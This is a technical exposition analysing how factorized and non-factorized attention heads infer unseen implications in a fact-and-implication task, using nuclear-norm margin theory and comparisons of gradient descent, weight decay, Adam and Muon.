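### The missing step to a global minimum

The theorem about the factorized model guarantees only a KKT point of the problem with two factors. The identity shows that this problem has the same global minima as the nuclear-norm problem, but a KKT point may not be a global minimum, because the problem with two factors is not convex. For example, if the factors are single numbers a and b with ab ≥ 1, then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both satisfy the constraint, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), does not.

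Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example of training that ends at such a point. Their model has four weights and the score u₁v₁ + 2u₂v₂, which must be positive. If u₁ and v₁ start at 1 and u₂ and v₂ start at 0, the last two never move, because the gradient of each is proportional to the other. The weights approach the direction u₁ = v₁ = 1, u₂ = v₂ = 0, for which half the sum of squares is 1. Using only the second pair would give the same score and reduce this value to 0.5. The limit is not a local minimum, since shifting a little weight to the second pair while keeping the score fixed also reduces the value.

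The fact-and-implication task also has KKT points that are not global minima. With 20 pairs and more training subjects than test subjects, the optimal matrix has rank 20, although an inner dimension of 4 is enough to fit the training data. Adding 124 columns of zeros to both factors of the solution with the lowest objective value at inner dimension 4 gives a KKT point of the problem with inner dimension 128, because the conditions hold trivially for columns of zeros. This point has rank at most 4, so it cannot be the optimum.

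Random starting weights make it unlikely that a column is exactly zero, and there is some reason to expect training to move away from these points. Let M be the sum of the margins' gradients with respect to W_OV, each multiplied by its α. The KKT conditions then become W_O = M W_V and W_V = Mᵀ W_O, so M has a singular value of 1 in every direction that the model uses. The point is a global minimum if no other singular value of M exceeds 1. If one does, a small component in that direction should grow faster than the components already in use, because late in training the weights move roughly in proportion to M. This argument is heuristic and only describes behavior near one point, so it does not prove where training ends.

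Vardi and colleagues show that gradient flow on a fully connected linear network of any depth converges in direction to a global minimum, provided that there are only two classes and the network has a single output. Huang and colleagues conjecture that this extends to more classes under mild assumptions, but leave the proof to future work. The extension matters because the difference between the two attention heads disappears in the proved case. With a single output, the product of the layers is a matrix with one row, which has at most one nonzero singular value, so its nuclear and Frobenius norms are equal.

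*An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) analyzes a related problem with many classes, in which training adjusts both the classifier's weights and the vectors that represent the examples. Gradient flow can get stuck at bad KKT points there too, but the objective always decreases in some direction from these points, so gradient descent can avoid them. This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it. Each example in that problem has its own vector, whereas questions in the fact-and-implication task share subject and relation vectors.

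The missing step matters because Huang and colleagues' next theorem, on whether a model infers unseen implications, assumes a solution of the relevant minimization problem. The first theorem supplies that solution for the non-factorized model, which completes the proof that this model fails to generalize when its attention weights are fixed. The proof that the factorized model generalizes still depends on the conjecture. The experiment in which the factorized model generalized is only indirect evidence for the conjecture, because Huang and colleagues trained with AdamW, and Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) prove in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* that Adam maximizes a margin under a different norm even in linear models.

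## The solution worked out: when an unseen implication is inferred, and how strongly

Both minimization problems have explicit solutions, and a very small case contains most of the argument. Take Alice and Raul, who share the pair of Paris and French, and record only how much each name raises the correct city or language above the alternatives:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | g |

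The training questions require the three known entries to be at least 1, and for now we can set them to exactly 1. No training question covers which language Raul speaks, so g can take any value. This is the matrix from the earlier comparison of norms. The Frobenius norm was smallest when g = 0, and the nuclear norm was smallest when g = 1, the same value as the known entries.

A short identity proves the result for the nuclear norm. The squares of the two singular values σ₁ and σ₂ add up to the squared Frobenius norm, and their product is the absolute value of the determinant, so

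‖A‖_*² = (σ₁ + σ₂)² = ‖A‖_F² + 2|det A|.

Here ‖A‖_F² is 3 + g² and the determinant is g − 1. The right-hand side equals (g − 1)² + 4 when g is at most 1 and (g + 1)² when g is greater than 1, so it is smallest at g = 1. The absolute value of the determinant is the area of the parallelogram spanned by the two columns, which is zero when one column is a multiple of the other. The nuclear norm therefore penalizes large entries, as the Frobenius norm does, and also penalizes columns that point in different directions.

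### Unequal numbers of training and test subjects

In the full task, each pair has m_train columns like Alice's and m_test columns like Raul's. Replacing k identical columns with a single column √k times as long does not change the nonzero singular values, so two columns are still enough:

| | Training subjects | Test subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | √m_train | √m_test |
| Implication | √m_train | g√m_test |

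The identity now gives

‖A‖_*² = 2m_train + m_test(1 + g²) + 2√(m_train m_test) |1 − g|.

For g up to 1, this is the same as

m_test (g − √(m_train/m_test))² + (√m_train + √m_test)².

If test subjects are at least as numerous as training subjects, the minimum is at g = √(m_train/m_test). If they are less numerous, that value is above 1, where the second formula no longer holds. The norm then falls until g reaches 1 and rises afterwards, so the minimum is at g = 1. The next table compares the best g with an empty gap and with a full copy:

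| m_train : m_test | Best g | Nuclear norm at g = 0 | Nuclear norm at best g | Nuclear norm at g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.58 | 2.91 | 2.73 | 2.83 |
| 1 : 4 | 0.50 | 3.16 | 3.00 | 3.16 |
| 1 : 100 | 0.10 | 11.05 | 11.00 | 14.21 |

A full copy gives a large norm when there are many test subjects, because each one needs an entry of size g. At a training-to-test split of 1:4, a full copy and an empty gap give the same norm, and the value of g that minimizes the norm is halfway between them. At 1:100, a full copy gives a much larger norm than an empty gap. Even then, raising g slightly above zero lowers the norm, because better-aligned columns reduce it in proportion to g, while the new entries increase it in proportion to g². An empty gap is therefore never optimal as long as each pair has at least one training subject.

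Minimizing the rank instead of the nuclear norm would give a different answer. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) notes that the first r rows and columns of a rank-r matrix determine all its other entries, provided that the block where they cross is invertible. Here r is 1, and the first row and column determine that g = 1 at every split. With 20 pairs and a split of 1:3, the matrix that minimizes the nuclear norm has rank 39, the same as the solution for the non-factorized model. A matrix of rank 20 would also fit the training data, and it would copy the implications at full strength. Low rank alone therefore doesn't explain why the factorized model generalizes.

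The guarantees that Recht and colleagues proved for random measurements do not apply here, because the missing entries form a solid block. Capponi and Stojnic (2024), in *Exact Error in Matrix Completion*, study such blocks in large matrices of approximately low rank. In one of their examples, a table of patients and dates, the missing block is what would have happened to transplant patients without surgery. They calculate the worst-case error of nuclear-norm minimization and find a sharp boundary, which depends on the size of the block and the rank, between settings where the error is guaranteed to stay finite and settings where it is not. In the fact-and-implication task, by contrast, the method copies the implication in full up to m_test = m_train, and the copy weakens gradually beyond that point.

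### From one pair to n pairs

Huang and colleagues use the symmetry of the data to reduce the full matrix to the small one. Suppose we take an optimal W_OV and swap Paris with Tokyo, French with Japanese, and the people of Paris with those of Tokyo. The constraints stay the same, and the singular values don't change because the swap only reorders rows and columns, so the new matrix is also optimal. The same is true if we swap two training subjects of every pair, or two test subjects.

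The average of all the matrices that such swaps can produce satisfies the constraints because the constraints are linear, and its nuclear norm is no larger than that of the original because the norm is convex. The average is therefore also optimal, and it treats all pairs alike, all training subjects alike and all test subjects alike. In each of the four blocks, telling pairs apart depends only on how far a subject's score for its own pair exceeds its score for any other pair. We call this difference p for the facts of training subjects, q for their implications, f for the facts of test subjects and g for their implications. The training questions require p, q and f to be at least 1.

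The last step separates two jobs that the matrix does. A list of n scores, one for each city, consists of its average and the deviations from that average. The deviations distinguish one city from another, and since they sum to zero they have n − 1 independent directions. In each of these directions, the full matrix acts like the small matrix with entries p, q, f and g. The averages only distinguish cities from languages. This is the job of the relation columns, and it adds at least √n to the nuclear norm. The minimum is therefore

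√n + (n − 1)(√m_train + √m_test) if m_test ≥ m_train, and

√n + (n − 1)√(2(m_train + m_test)) otherwise.

In the task with four people, the smallest possible nuclear norm is √2 + 2, or about 3.41. The matrix that gave the languages of Raul and Omar has this norm after halving. The matrix with zeros for their languages, also halved, has the smallest possible Frobenius norm.

In the optimal matrix, each subject contributes 1 − 1/n to the answers of its own pair and −1/n to all others. For the implications of test subjects, both numbers are multiplied by g. Each relation contributes ½ to answers of the right kind and −½ to answers of the wrong kind. With two cities and a split of 1:4, the scores for Raul's language are:

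| Answer | From "Raul" | From "speaks" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Japanese | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Paris | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Tokyo | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

French wins, with a margin of 0.5 over Japanese. For training questions, the smallest margin is 1.

### The theorem about the two models

Huang and colleagues' second theorem states the result for both attention heads, assuming that there are at least two pairs and that each head has reached a solution of its minimization problem. For the factorized model, the margin on the implication of a test subject satisfies

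h ≥ min(√(m_train/m_test), 1)

against every wrong answer. For the non-factorized model, the margin against every wrong implication is exactly 0. The explicit solution shows that the factorized model attains its lower bound when the wrong answer is another language. Its margins over cities are at least as large.

The non-factorized model still learns that the answer is a language. But the correct language outscores the subject's own city by only 1/n, or 0.05 with 20 pairs, because the model adds a strong preference for that city and nothing for the language. Huang and colleagues explain the zeros by saying that training leaves these weights untouched. This is not quite accurate, because each time the model is trained to name Raul's city, softmax also lowers the scores of all the languages. But this effect never favors French over Japanese, and it fades as the model assigns the city a higher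 probability. The other weights keep growing, so in the limiting direction the entries for Raul's languages are zero.

Huang and colleagues used CVXPY to solve both the nuclear-norm and Frobenius problems for a small case with three pairs and 12 subjects. The formulas predict entries of 2/3 and −1/3 for every subject in the nuclear-norm solution, and zeros for test implications in the Frobenius solution. The solver's matrices showed this contrast, with the test-implication block filled in the nuclear-norm solution and empty in the Frobenius one. But because training subjects outnumbered test subjects, this check covers only the case g = 1 and doesn't test the square root in the theorem.

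Their main training run used a split of 1:3, for which the theorem predicts a margin of 0.58. The test loss fell to zero, but this doesn't confirm the predicted margin, since any positive margin eventually gives zero loss if the weights keep growing. A sharper test would compare the entries of the test-implication block with those of the training block at several splits.

### Is the solution unique?

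The theorem covers every solution of the minimization problem, whereas averaging proves only that a symmetric solution exists. The difference matters because several matrices can tie for the smallest nuclear norm. *Flatness of the nuclear norm sphere, simultaneous polarization, and uniqueness* (Hoheisel and Paquette, 2022) characterizes when the set of matrices with a given nuclear norm contains straight line segments. If every point on such a segment satisfies the constraints of a minimization problem, all of them can be solutions, as in the earlier example with two known diagonal entries.

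A tie also appears in the proof by Huang and colleagues. So far p, q and f were all 1, but the constraints allow larger values. When test subjects outnumber training subjects, the small matrix has the same minimum norm for every p from 1 to (m_test/m_train)^¼, provided that q and f are 1 and

g = p√(m_train/m_test).

Raising p and g together makes the entries larger but also brings the columns closer to the same direction, and the two effects cancel exactly. At a split of 1:4, for example, p can be anywhere from 1 to 1.41, which puts g between 0.50 and 0.71. The theorem's lower bound holds for every tied solution, because the training questions require p to be at least 1 and g grows in proportion to p. A tied solution can also infer the implication more strongly than this bound.

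The relation columns break this tie in the full problem. If p is larger than q, Alice's name raises the score for Paris more than the score for French, so the "speaks" column must shift the scores further toward languages. The part of the nuclear norm that comes from separating cities from languages then rises above √n. Only p = 1 keeps both parts of the norm at their minimum, so the symmetric solution is unique.

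Huang and colleagues still have to exclude asymmetric solutions, and they do so with a regularity assumption. They assume that any solution either is symmetric or has at least one column whose entries do not add up to zero. No solution can have such a column, so the assumption amounts to assuming that every solution is symmetric, which the proof was supposed to establish. Adding the same number to every entry of a column changes no margin, so we can subtract each column's average without breaking a constraint. This subtraction is equivalent to rotating the matrix and deleting one row. Hoheisel and Paquette prove that deleting a block of columns from a matrix lowers its nuclear norm unless the block is zero, and the same is true of rows. Subtracting the averages therefore lowers the nuclear norm of any matrix with a nonzero column sum, so such a matrix cannot be a solution.

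The theorem doesn't need the assumption, because a direct argument gives uniqueness. For m_test ≥ m_train, let Z be a matrix of the same shape as W_OV with these entries:

| Columns | Fact rows | Implication rows |
|---|---|---|
| Training subjects | 0 | (1 − 1/n)/√m_train for the own pair, −1/(n√m_train) for others |
| Test subjects | (1 − 1/n)/√m_test for the own pair, −1/(n√m_test) for others | 0 |
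| First relation | 1/(2√n) | −1/(2√n) |
| Second relation | −1/(2√n) | 1/(2√n) |

No singular value of Z exceeds 1, so the nuclear norm of any W is at least ⟨Z, W⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. This sum is also a weighted sum of the training margins of W, with nonnegative weights that add up to √n + (n − 1)(√m_train + √m_test). If all the margins are at least 1, the nuclear norm is therefore at least this total, which is the minimum found above.

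A matrix that attains the minimum must have a margin of exactly 1 wherever the weight is positive, and it must share its singular vectors with Z. These conditions and the other constraints leave only the symmetric solution. A similar matrix Z works when training subjects outnumber test subjects. The margin formula is therefore exact for every solution, but it is still a conjecture that gradient descent on the factorized model reaches a solution.

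### How much depends on the tidy data

The symmetry argument requires every pair to have the same number of training subjects and the same number of test subjects. If Paris had ten training subjects and Tokyo had one, swapping the two cities would change the constraints. No single ratio would then describe the data, and the formula would not apply.

The inference also weakens sharply when the pairing isn't exact. Suppose there are two cities, each with four training subjects and four test subjects. If everyone speaks the language of their city, the margin g is 1. If one training subject in each city speaks the other city's language instead, minimizing the nuclear norm gives a g of only about 0.22, so the model still ranks French first for Raul, but by much less. In the small matrix, a typical training subject has the column (1, 1) and an exception has the column (1, −1), which is perpendicular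 to it. Raul's column can no longer line up with all the others, so copying the majority reduces the nuclear norm by less.

One-hot vectors make the subjects' names unrelated to one another. The result would be the same for any perpendicular vectors of length one, since rotating the columns of a matrix does not change its singular values. But if the vectors for "Raul" and "Omar" overlapped, raising the score of French for Raul would also raise it for Omar, and the columns of W_OV could no longer vary separately. The theorem also fixes the attention weights, so it doesn't show whether the head would learn to attend equally to the subject and the relation.

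### What "sample-efficient" means here

Huang and colleagues call out-of-context reasoning sample-efficient because the margin is positive as soon as each pair has one training subject. The bound depends only on the ratio of training to test subjects, not on the number of pairs or the total number of subjects. They suggest this explains why a few examples were enough in their experiments with pretrained models, where each pair had four training subjects and 16 test subjects. For that split, the formula gives a margin of 0.5.

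"Sample efficiency" has a narrower meaning here than usual. In learning theory, it concerns how many randomly drawn examples a method needs to reach a given accuracy. Here the examples follow the rule without exception, and the theorem describes the end of training. It does not cover how many steps the model needs, and the weights' direction may converge very slowly. The model also still needs at least one example per pair, so 20 pairs require at least 20 training subjects. Learning that people in Paris speak French does not help with a city whose language never appears in training.

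Because of this ratio, adding facts to the training data can shrink the margin. With one training subject and one test subject per pair, the margin is 1. Adding the home cities of 99 more people per pair lowers it to 0.1, even though every new fact is true and none conflicts with the rule. With 100 test subjects, a margin of 1 would require at least 100 training subjects, and a margin of 0.5 would require 25. A single training subject is enough to make the correct implication rank first, but the size of the margin depends on how common such subjects are.

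## How the result depends on the optimizer, weight decay and length of training

The theorem about the factorized model assumes plain gradient descent with small steps, no weight decay and training that never stops. Developers of language models use optimizers such as AdamW and Muon, apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and stop when the budget runs out. Huang and colleagues also trained with AdamW. Each of these differences can change which solution training finds, although weight decay helps the theory.

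### Weight decay as a nuclear-norm penalty

Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero during training. In its simplest form, it adds the squared weights to the loss, so with a penalty of strength λ the factorized model minimizes

L(W_O W_Vᵀ) + (λ/2)(‖W_O‖_F² + ‖W_V‖_F²).

For a given product W_O W_Vᵀ, the smallest possible value of the second term is λ‖W_O W_Vᵀ‖_*, because a matrix's nuclear norm is the minimum, over all ways of splitting it into two factors, of half the sum of the factors' squared Frobenius norms. Gradient descent's implicit bias toward a small nuclear norm is now an explicit part of the objective.

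Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that training does find this cheapest split. Let G be the gradient of L with respect to the product. Where the penalized loss has zero gradient,

G W_V = −λW_O and Gᵀ W_O = −λW_V.

Multiplying the first equation by W_Oᵀ and the second by W_Vᵀ gives left-hand sides that are transposes of each other, so W_OᵀW_O = W_VᵀW_V. The penalty on two factors balanced in this way is exactly the nuclear norm of their product. Under gradient flow, the imbalance W_OᵀW_O − W_VᵀW_V shrinks as e^(−2λt), so the penalty acts as a nuclear norm penalty well before training converges. Kobayashi and colleagues also show that the local minima of the two penalized losses correspond, except that the inner dimension limits the rank.

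For the fact-and-implication task, this removes the need for the conjecture about global minima. With fixed attention weights, the loss and the nuclear norm are convex in W_OV, so every local minimum of the penalized loss is a global minimum if the inner dimension is large enough not to limit the rank. As λ approaches zero, the weights at the minimum grow, and their direction approaches the one with the largest margin for a given nuclear norm. The factorized model then infers Raul's language. Training could still stall at a saddle point, for example if all the weights start at zero.

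Weight decay does not make the non-factorized model generalize, because it penalizes the squared Frobenius norm of that model's matrix. French and Japanese still get equal scores for Raul at the minimum. Kobayashi and colleagues illustrate the difference between factorized and non-factorized models by fitting a matrix under squared error. If the target's singular values are 1, 0.6 and 0.2 and λ is 0.4, their formulas give singular values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 for a product of two factors. For a single matrix, all three values are divided by 1.4, so the rank stays at three.

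AdamW applies the decay separately from the gradient, so these proofs do not cover it exactly. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore trained transformers with 125 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that stronger decay lowered the rank of the output-value matrices. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, the nuclear norm of each head's matrix product almost equaled half the sum of its factors' squared norms. This is weaker evidence for an effect of decay than it seems, because the imbalance stays constant under gradient flow without decay, so factors that start small remain nearly balanced anyway.

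*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a less favorable result for OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The attention matrices stayed near full rank at the default weight decay, and the output-value product did so even at a decay of 1.0, ten times the value reported for GPT-3 and LLaMA. A high rank does not rule out a nuclear-norm effect, and rank is a poor test for one, because the predicted solution for 20 pairs and a 1:3 split itself has rank 39 out of a possible 40.

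Weight decay probably doesn't explain the factorized model's success in Huang and colleagues' experiment either. They don't report its strength, but at a common default of 0.01, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by only about 10% over their 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005.

### Adam and the largest single weight

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical recent size, so a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. Fan and colleagues prove that, for linear models with any number of answers, Adam maximizes the margin relative to the largest absolute entry of the weight matrix. With a suitably decaying learning rate, the gap to the best margin after t steps shrinks roughly as 1/t^(1/3), much faster than the 1/log t rate of gradient descent.

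In the task with four people, minimizing this norm does not determine Raul's language. The training questions require some entries to reach ½ or −½, so the norm cannot be less than ½. The scores that "Raul" contributes to French and Japanese can take any values between −½ and ½ without increasing the norm. Matrices that answer "French", answer "Japanese" or favor neither can therefore all have the same minimum norm.

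The path of training determines which of the tied solutions the model reaches. The only training question about Raul asks for a city, so French and Japanese are equally wrong answers. If all the weights start at zero, the entries for the two languages receive the same gradient at every step, and Adam changes them by the same amount. The non-factorized model therefore still fails, but because of this symmetry rather than the norm.

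The closest result for the factorized model is in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026). They show that Adam leads to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the largest absolute weight in the whole network. Their proof covers deep linear networks but only two classes, and it assumes that the direction of the weights converges. They also tested the prediction by training two-layer networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits. Signum (a simplified relative of Adam) and Adam reached the largest margins when margins were measured relative to the largest absolute weight, while normalized gradient descent reached the largest margins relative to the Euclidean norm.

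If the result extends to more answers, it still doesn't settle Raul's language. The following vectors, with an inner dimension of four, answer all six training questions with margins of at least 1:

| Token | Vector, multiplied by 2 |
|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Tokyo | (1, −1, −1, −1) |
| French | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Japanese | (−1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Alice | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Mei | (−1, −1, −1, −1) |
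| lives in | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| speaks | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Raul | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Omar | (1, −1, −1, 1) |

Every weight is ½ or −½, and no set of four-number vectors meets the constraints with a smaller maximum weight. Yet the model places Raul in Paris and answers that he speaks Japanese, with a margin of 1. If Raul had Alice's vector and Omar had Mei's, the maximum weight would be the same and the model would answer "French". Repeating each vector 32 times and rescaling it produces the same tie at an inner dimension of 128.

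AdamW's weight decay changes the limit but not the norm. Gronich and Vardi cite a proof by Xie and Li (2024) that AdamW leads to KKT points of the loss under a cap on the largest weight. Kobayashi and colleagues do recover the squared penalty for AdamW, but only under simplifying assumptions. So neither the nuclear-norm theorem nor Adam's own norm explains why the factorized model generalized when Huang and colleagues trained it with AdamW. A more likely explanation is that the model uses one vector for Raul in every question, so learning the city also changes the scores of the languages.

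Practical versions of Adam add a tiny stability constant to the denominator, and once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam's steps become proportional to them, as in gradient descent. In Fan and colleagues' experiments with linear models, the weights first moved toward the solution for the largest entry and later toward the one for the Euclidean norm. They note that with the constants used in practice, the second phase would take unrealistically long to begin.

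### Muon and the largest singular value

Muon, which developers have used to train large language models, updates each weight matrix as a whole. Its exact form takes the singular value decomposition of the averaged gradient and replaces every nonzero singular value with 1. Fan and colleagues prove that the version without averaging, called spectral descent, maximizes the margin relative to the spectral norm (the largest singular value).

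For the non-factorized model with four people, the spectral norm favors the wrong answer. These three matrices all have a smallest training margin of 1:

| Raul's language according to the matrix | Spectral norm |
|---|---|
| French | 2.00 |
| Undecided | 1.62 |
| Japanese | 1.41 |

The smallest spectral norm of any matrix that fits the training data is 1.41, and every matrix with this norm gives the answer "Japanese" with a margin of 1. The small table with one missing entry shows why. Its known entries are all 1, so filling the gap with −1 makes the two columns perpendicular and the two singular values equal. Minimizing the spectral norm favors columns that point in different directions, while minimizing the nuclear norm favors columns that line up.

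The effect begins with the first update from zero weights. The part of the gradient that distinguishes the two cities and the two languages has the pattern (1, 1) in the row for facts and (1, 0) in the row for implications, where the zero is the entry for Raul's language. Muon sets both singular values to 1, which turns these rows into (0.45, 0.89) and (0.89, −0.45). It therefore lowers the score of French for Raul relative to Japanese, although no training question was about Raul's language.

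Separating the output and value matrices should make no difference here. Gronich and Vardi show that when Muon trains several matrices, it favors solutions in which the largest of their spectral norms is small, with the same restrictions as for Adam. The best split of W_OV gives each factor the square roots of W_OV's singular values, so the global minimum again has the smallest spectral norm of W_OV. With 20 pairs and four subjects per pair, however, correct, undecided and wrong solutions tie for the smallest norm, so the norm no longer favors the wrong answer. They tie because just separating facts from implications requires a spectral norm of √20, or about 4.47, while copying the implications in full requires only 2.83.

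In practice, Muon only approximates the decomposition. It divides the gradient by its norm plus a small constant, then applies five rounds of a polynomial, called Newton–Schulz iterations. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove for linear models with two classes that these modifications change the limit to the Frobenius solution. Once the gradient is tiny, the constant dominates the denominator and the polynomial acts almost linearly, so Muon becomes gradient descent with a fixed step size. With the default constant of 10⁻⁷, this happens extremely late, because five rounds multiply very small singular values by about 485 and the gradient norm must therefore fall below roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ before the update becomes linear.

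On this task, a preference for the spectral norm would hurt, but on other data it could help. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) cautions that results about implicit bias do not by themselves show that one optimizer generalizes better than another. The predictions for Muon are untested on the fact-and-implication task, for which Huang and colleagues used only AdamW. Training the non-factorized model with exact Muon on two cities would be a strong test, because the theory predicts systematic errors rather than guessing.

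### Norm or rank

Researchers disagreed about what gradient descent minimizes in factorized models before anyone applied the idea to out-of-context reasoning. The dispute concerned matrix completion where the matrix is written as a product of factors with very small initial values. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) recounts an early conjecture that gradient descent finds the completion with the smallest nuclear norm.

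*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) cast doubt on the idea that gradient descent on factorized models minimizes the nuclear norm. When few entries were known, factorized models recovered low-rank matrices more accurately than nuclear-norm minimization did, and adding more factors strengthened the tendency toward low rank. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) proved that gradient descent drives every norm toward infinity on some completion problems. They suggested that gradient descent minimizes rank instead.

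A matrix's norm can grow while the matrix gets closer to low rank. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has a missing top-left entry x, a bottom-right entry of 0 and 1 in the other two positions. Both the nuclear and the Frobenius norm are smallest at x = 0, where the two singular values are equal. The product of the singular values is 1 for every x, so as x grows from 0, one grows and the other shrinks. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is close to rank one relative to its size.

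Later work also focused on rank. Kobayashi and colleagues cite Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) among those who showed that small initial weights lead to low rank in deep linear networks. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* extends the analysis from matrices to tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions).

These findings do not contradict the theorem about the factorized model, because they concern squared error, where training can end at finite weights, while the theorem describes weights that grow without limit. But a model trained for finitely many steps may still show the preference for low rank.

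The two accounts make different predictions when test subjects outnumber training subjects. With two cities and one training subject and four test subjects per city, the candidates are:

| | Smallest nuclear norm | Full copy |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the unseen implication | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Rank | 3 | 2 |
| Nuclear norm | 4.41 | 4.58 |

Rank two is the lowest rank that can fit the training data, because a rank-one model's scores depend on a single number and at most two of the four answers can ever score highest. Low rank allows a full copy but doesn't by itself force one, while the smallest nuclear norm rules it out. Huang and colleagues report near-zero test loss and similar weight patterns in the training and test blocks. These results are compatible with either account, so an experiment to distinguish the two would have to compare the test margin with the smallest training margin.

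### Stopping after a finite number of steps

Whether a model trains its matrices separately also affects the order in which it learns. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. The loss stayed flat and then dropped abruptly once when they merged the key and query matrices, but it fell in stages when they trained the two separately, as the model used progressively more of the main directions in the data. They attribute the stages to a very large number of points where training nearly stops before moving on. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* also derives staged learning in a simplified transformer, with timing that depends on the covariance of the inputs.

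Neither analysis covers facts stored in the weights, and Zhang and colleagues vary the key and query matrices rather than the output and value matrices. But a similar calculation is possible for the fact-and-implication task if the attention weights are fixed and gradient flow starts from very small weights. Each matrix in the factorized model then grows in proportion to the other, so the weights grow exponentially faster along the directions where the gradient's singular values are largest.

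With two cities and a split of 1:4, the largest singular value is about 5.3 and belongs to the direction that separates cities from languages. The model therefore learns first which kind of answer a question requires. Next comes a direction with a singular value of 2.3, which separates the Paris–French pair from the Tokyo–Japanese pair. In the small table of facts and implications, this part of the gradient has rows (1, 2) and (1, 0). Its leading direction gives the training subject a weight of 0.53 and the four test subjects a combined weight of 0.85, or 0.43 each. When this direction dominates, Raul's preference for French is thus 0.81 times as strong as Alice's. The same calculation for other splits gives:

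| m_train : m_test | Raul's preference relative to Alice's, early in training | At the nuclear-norm solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 1 : 4 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1 : 100 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Having more test subjects strengthens the copy early in training, because their facts help build the direction that Alice and Raul share, but weakens it at the limit, because each additional entry adds to the norm. In the non-factorized model, the preference stays at zero throughout training.

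The early values may be more relevant to real training runs than the limit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained models for 100 updates, each using all the training examples. The highest learning rate they tried was 0.0003, and an Adam step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so hardly any weight could move by more than about 0.03. They found that the results depended on the learning rate, and they reported the best result from six learning rates for each model and pair of relations. The nuclear-norm theorem does not predict this dependence, because any sufficiently small step size leads to the same kind of solution in the limit it describes.

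## What changes when the attention weights are also trained

The margin formula assumes that the head gives the subject and the relation the same fixed attention weight. A real head learns its attention weights while it learns the answers. In the fact-and-implication task, this adds only one number per token. Every question ends with the same marker, so with one-hot vectors the key-query matrix matters only through k(z), the attention weight that the end marker gives to token z. When the question asks for Raul's language, the logit of an answer a is

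k(Raul) W_OV(a, Raul) + k(speaks) W_OV(a, speaks) + k(end) W_OV(a, end).

Without softmax, these weights can grow without limit.

### The non-factorized model still guesses

Huang and colleagues' third theorem covers the non-factorized model when gradient flow trains both W_OV and W_KQ. Every entry of W_OV starts at the same positive number α, and every attention weight starts at α√(|A| + 1), where |A| is the number of answers. Under these conditions, the test loss never falls below ln n during training, where n is the number of implications. With 20 languages, this lower bound is about 3.0, the loss from guessing evenly among them. At the start, the model gives all 40 answers equal probability, so the loss is ln 40, or about 3.7.

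The proof uses symmetry, as the task with four people illustrates. Suppose we swap Paris with Tokyo, French with Japanese, Alice with Mei, and Raul with Omar. The set of six training triples and the starting weights are unchanged by the swap. Gradient flow has no randomness, so the weights are also unchanged under the swap at every later time. The token "speaks" must therefore always contribute as much to French as to Japanese, as must "lives in" and the end marker. For Alice, the swap implies only that her score for French equals Mei's score for Japanese, so the model can still learn both of their languages.

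That leaves Raul's own column, which only the question about Raul's city trains. If this question makes up a share q of the training data, then

d/dt W_OV(French, Raul) = −q k(Raul) P(French | Raul lives in),

and the same equation holds for Japanese. The two entries start equal and receive equal updates, so they stay equal, as they did under Adam. When the question asks for Raul's language, French therefore gets a probability of at most one half. With n languages the limit is 1/n, which gives a loss of at least ln n.

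Huang and colleagues try to do this with a single relabeling that moves the training subjects to other cities but leaves the test subjects where they are. This does not preserve the training data, because Raul would still live in Paris after Alice had moved to Tokyo. Their lemma about the gradient therefore fails for some weights. The theorem is still correct, since the two separate steps above give the same bound.

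### How much the uniform start matters

The starting weights come from Nichani and colleagues. The factor √(|A| + 1) keeps the attention weights positive. It makes the difference between k(z)² and the sum of the squared entries in column z of W_OV start at α², and gradient flow conserves this difference, so no attention weight can fall below α.

Developers start from small random weights instead, and these break the tie between French and Japanese. Training on Raul's city pushes the more probable language down faster, which narrows the gap, but this effect fades as the predicted probability of the city approaches 1. At the same time, k(Raul) grows and multiplies whatever gap remains. One language may slowly become more probable than the others, but no training example makes French more likely than the other languages, so with 20 languages the model should be right about one time in 20. A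 lucky run can beat the floor, but the average over many runs should not.

If the factorized model also had a uniform start, with all entries of W_O and W_V at the same value, the swap would force the output vectors of French and Japanese to stay identical. The model then could not tell the two languages apart, even for Alice, whose language is in the training data. A theorem about the factorized model needs a less symmetric start, and the proof above does not work from such a start.

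### The missing theorem for the factorized model

No theorem yet shows that the factorized model generalizes when its attention is trained. Huang and colleagues leave this case to future work because of "higher-order interaction terms between parameters". Each logit is a sum of products of three trained weights, one from W_O, one from W_V and one attention weight, so how fast each weight changes depends on the other two.

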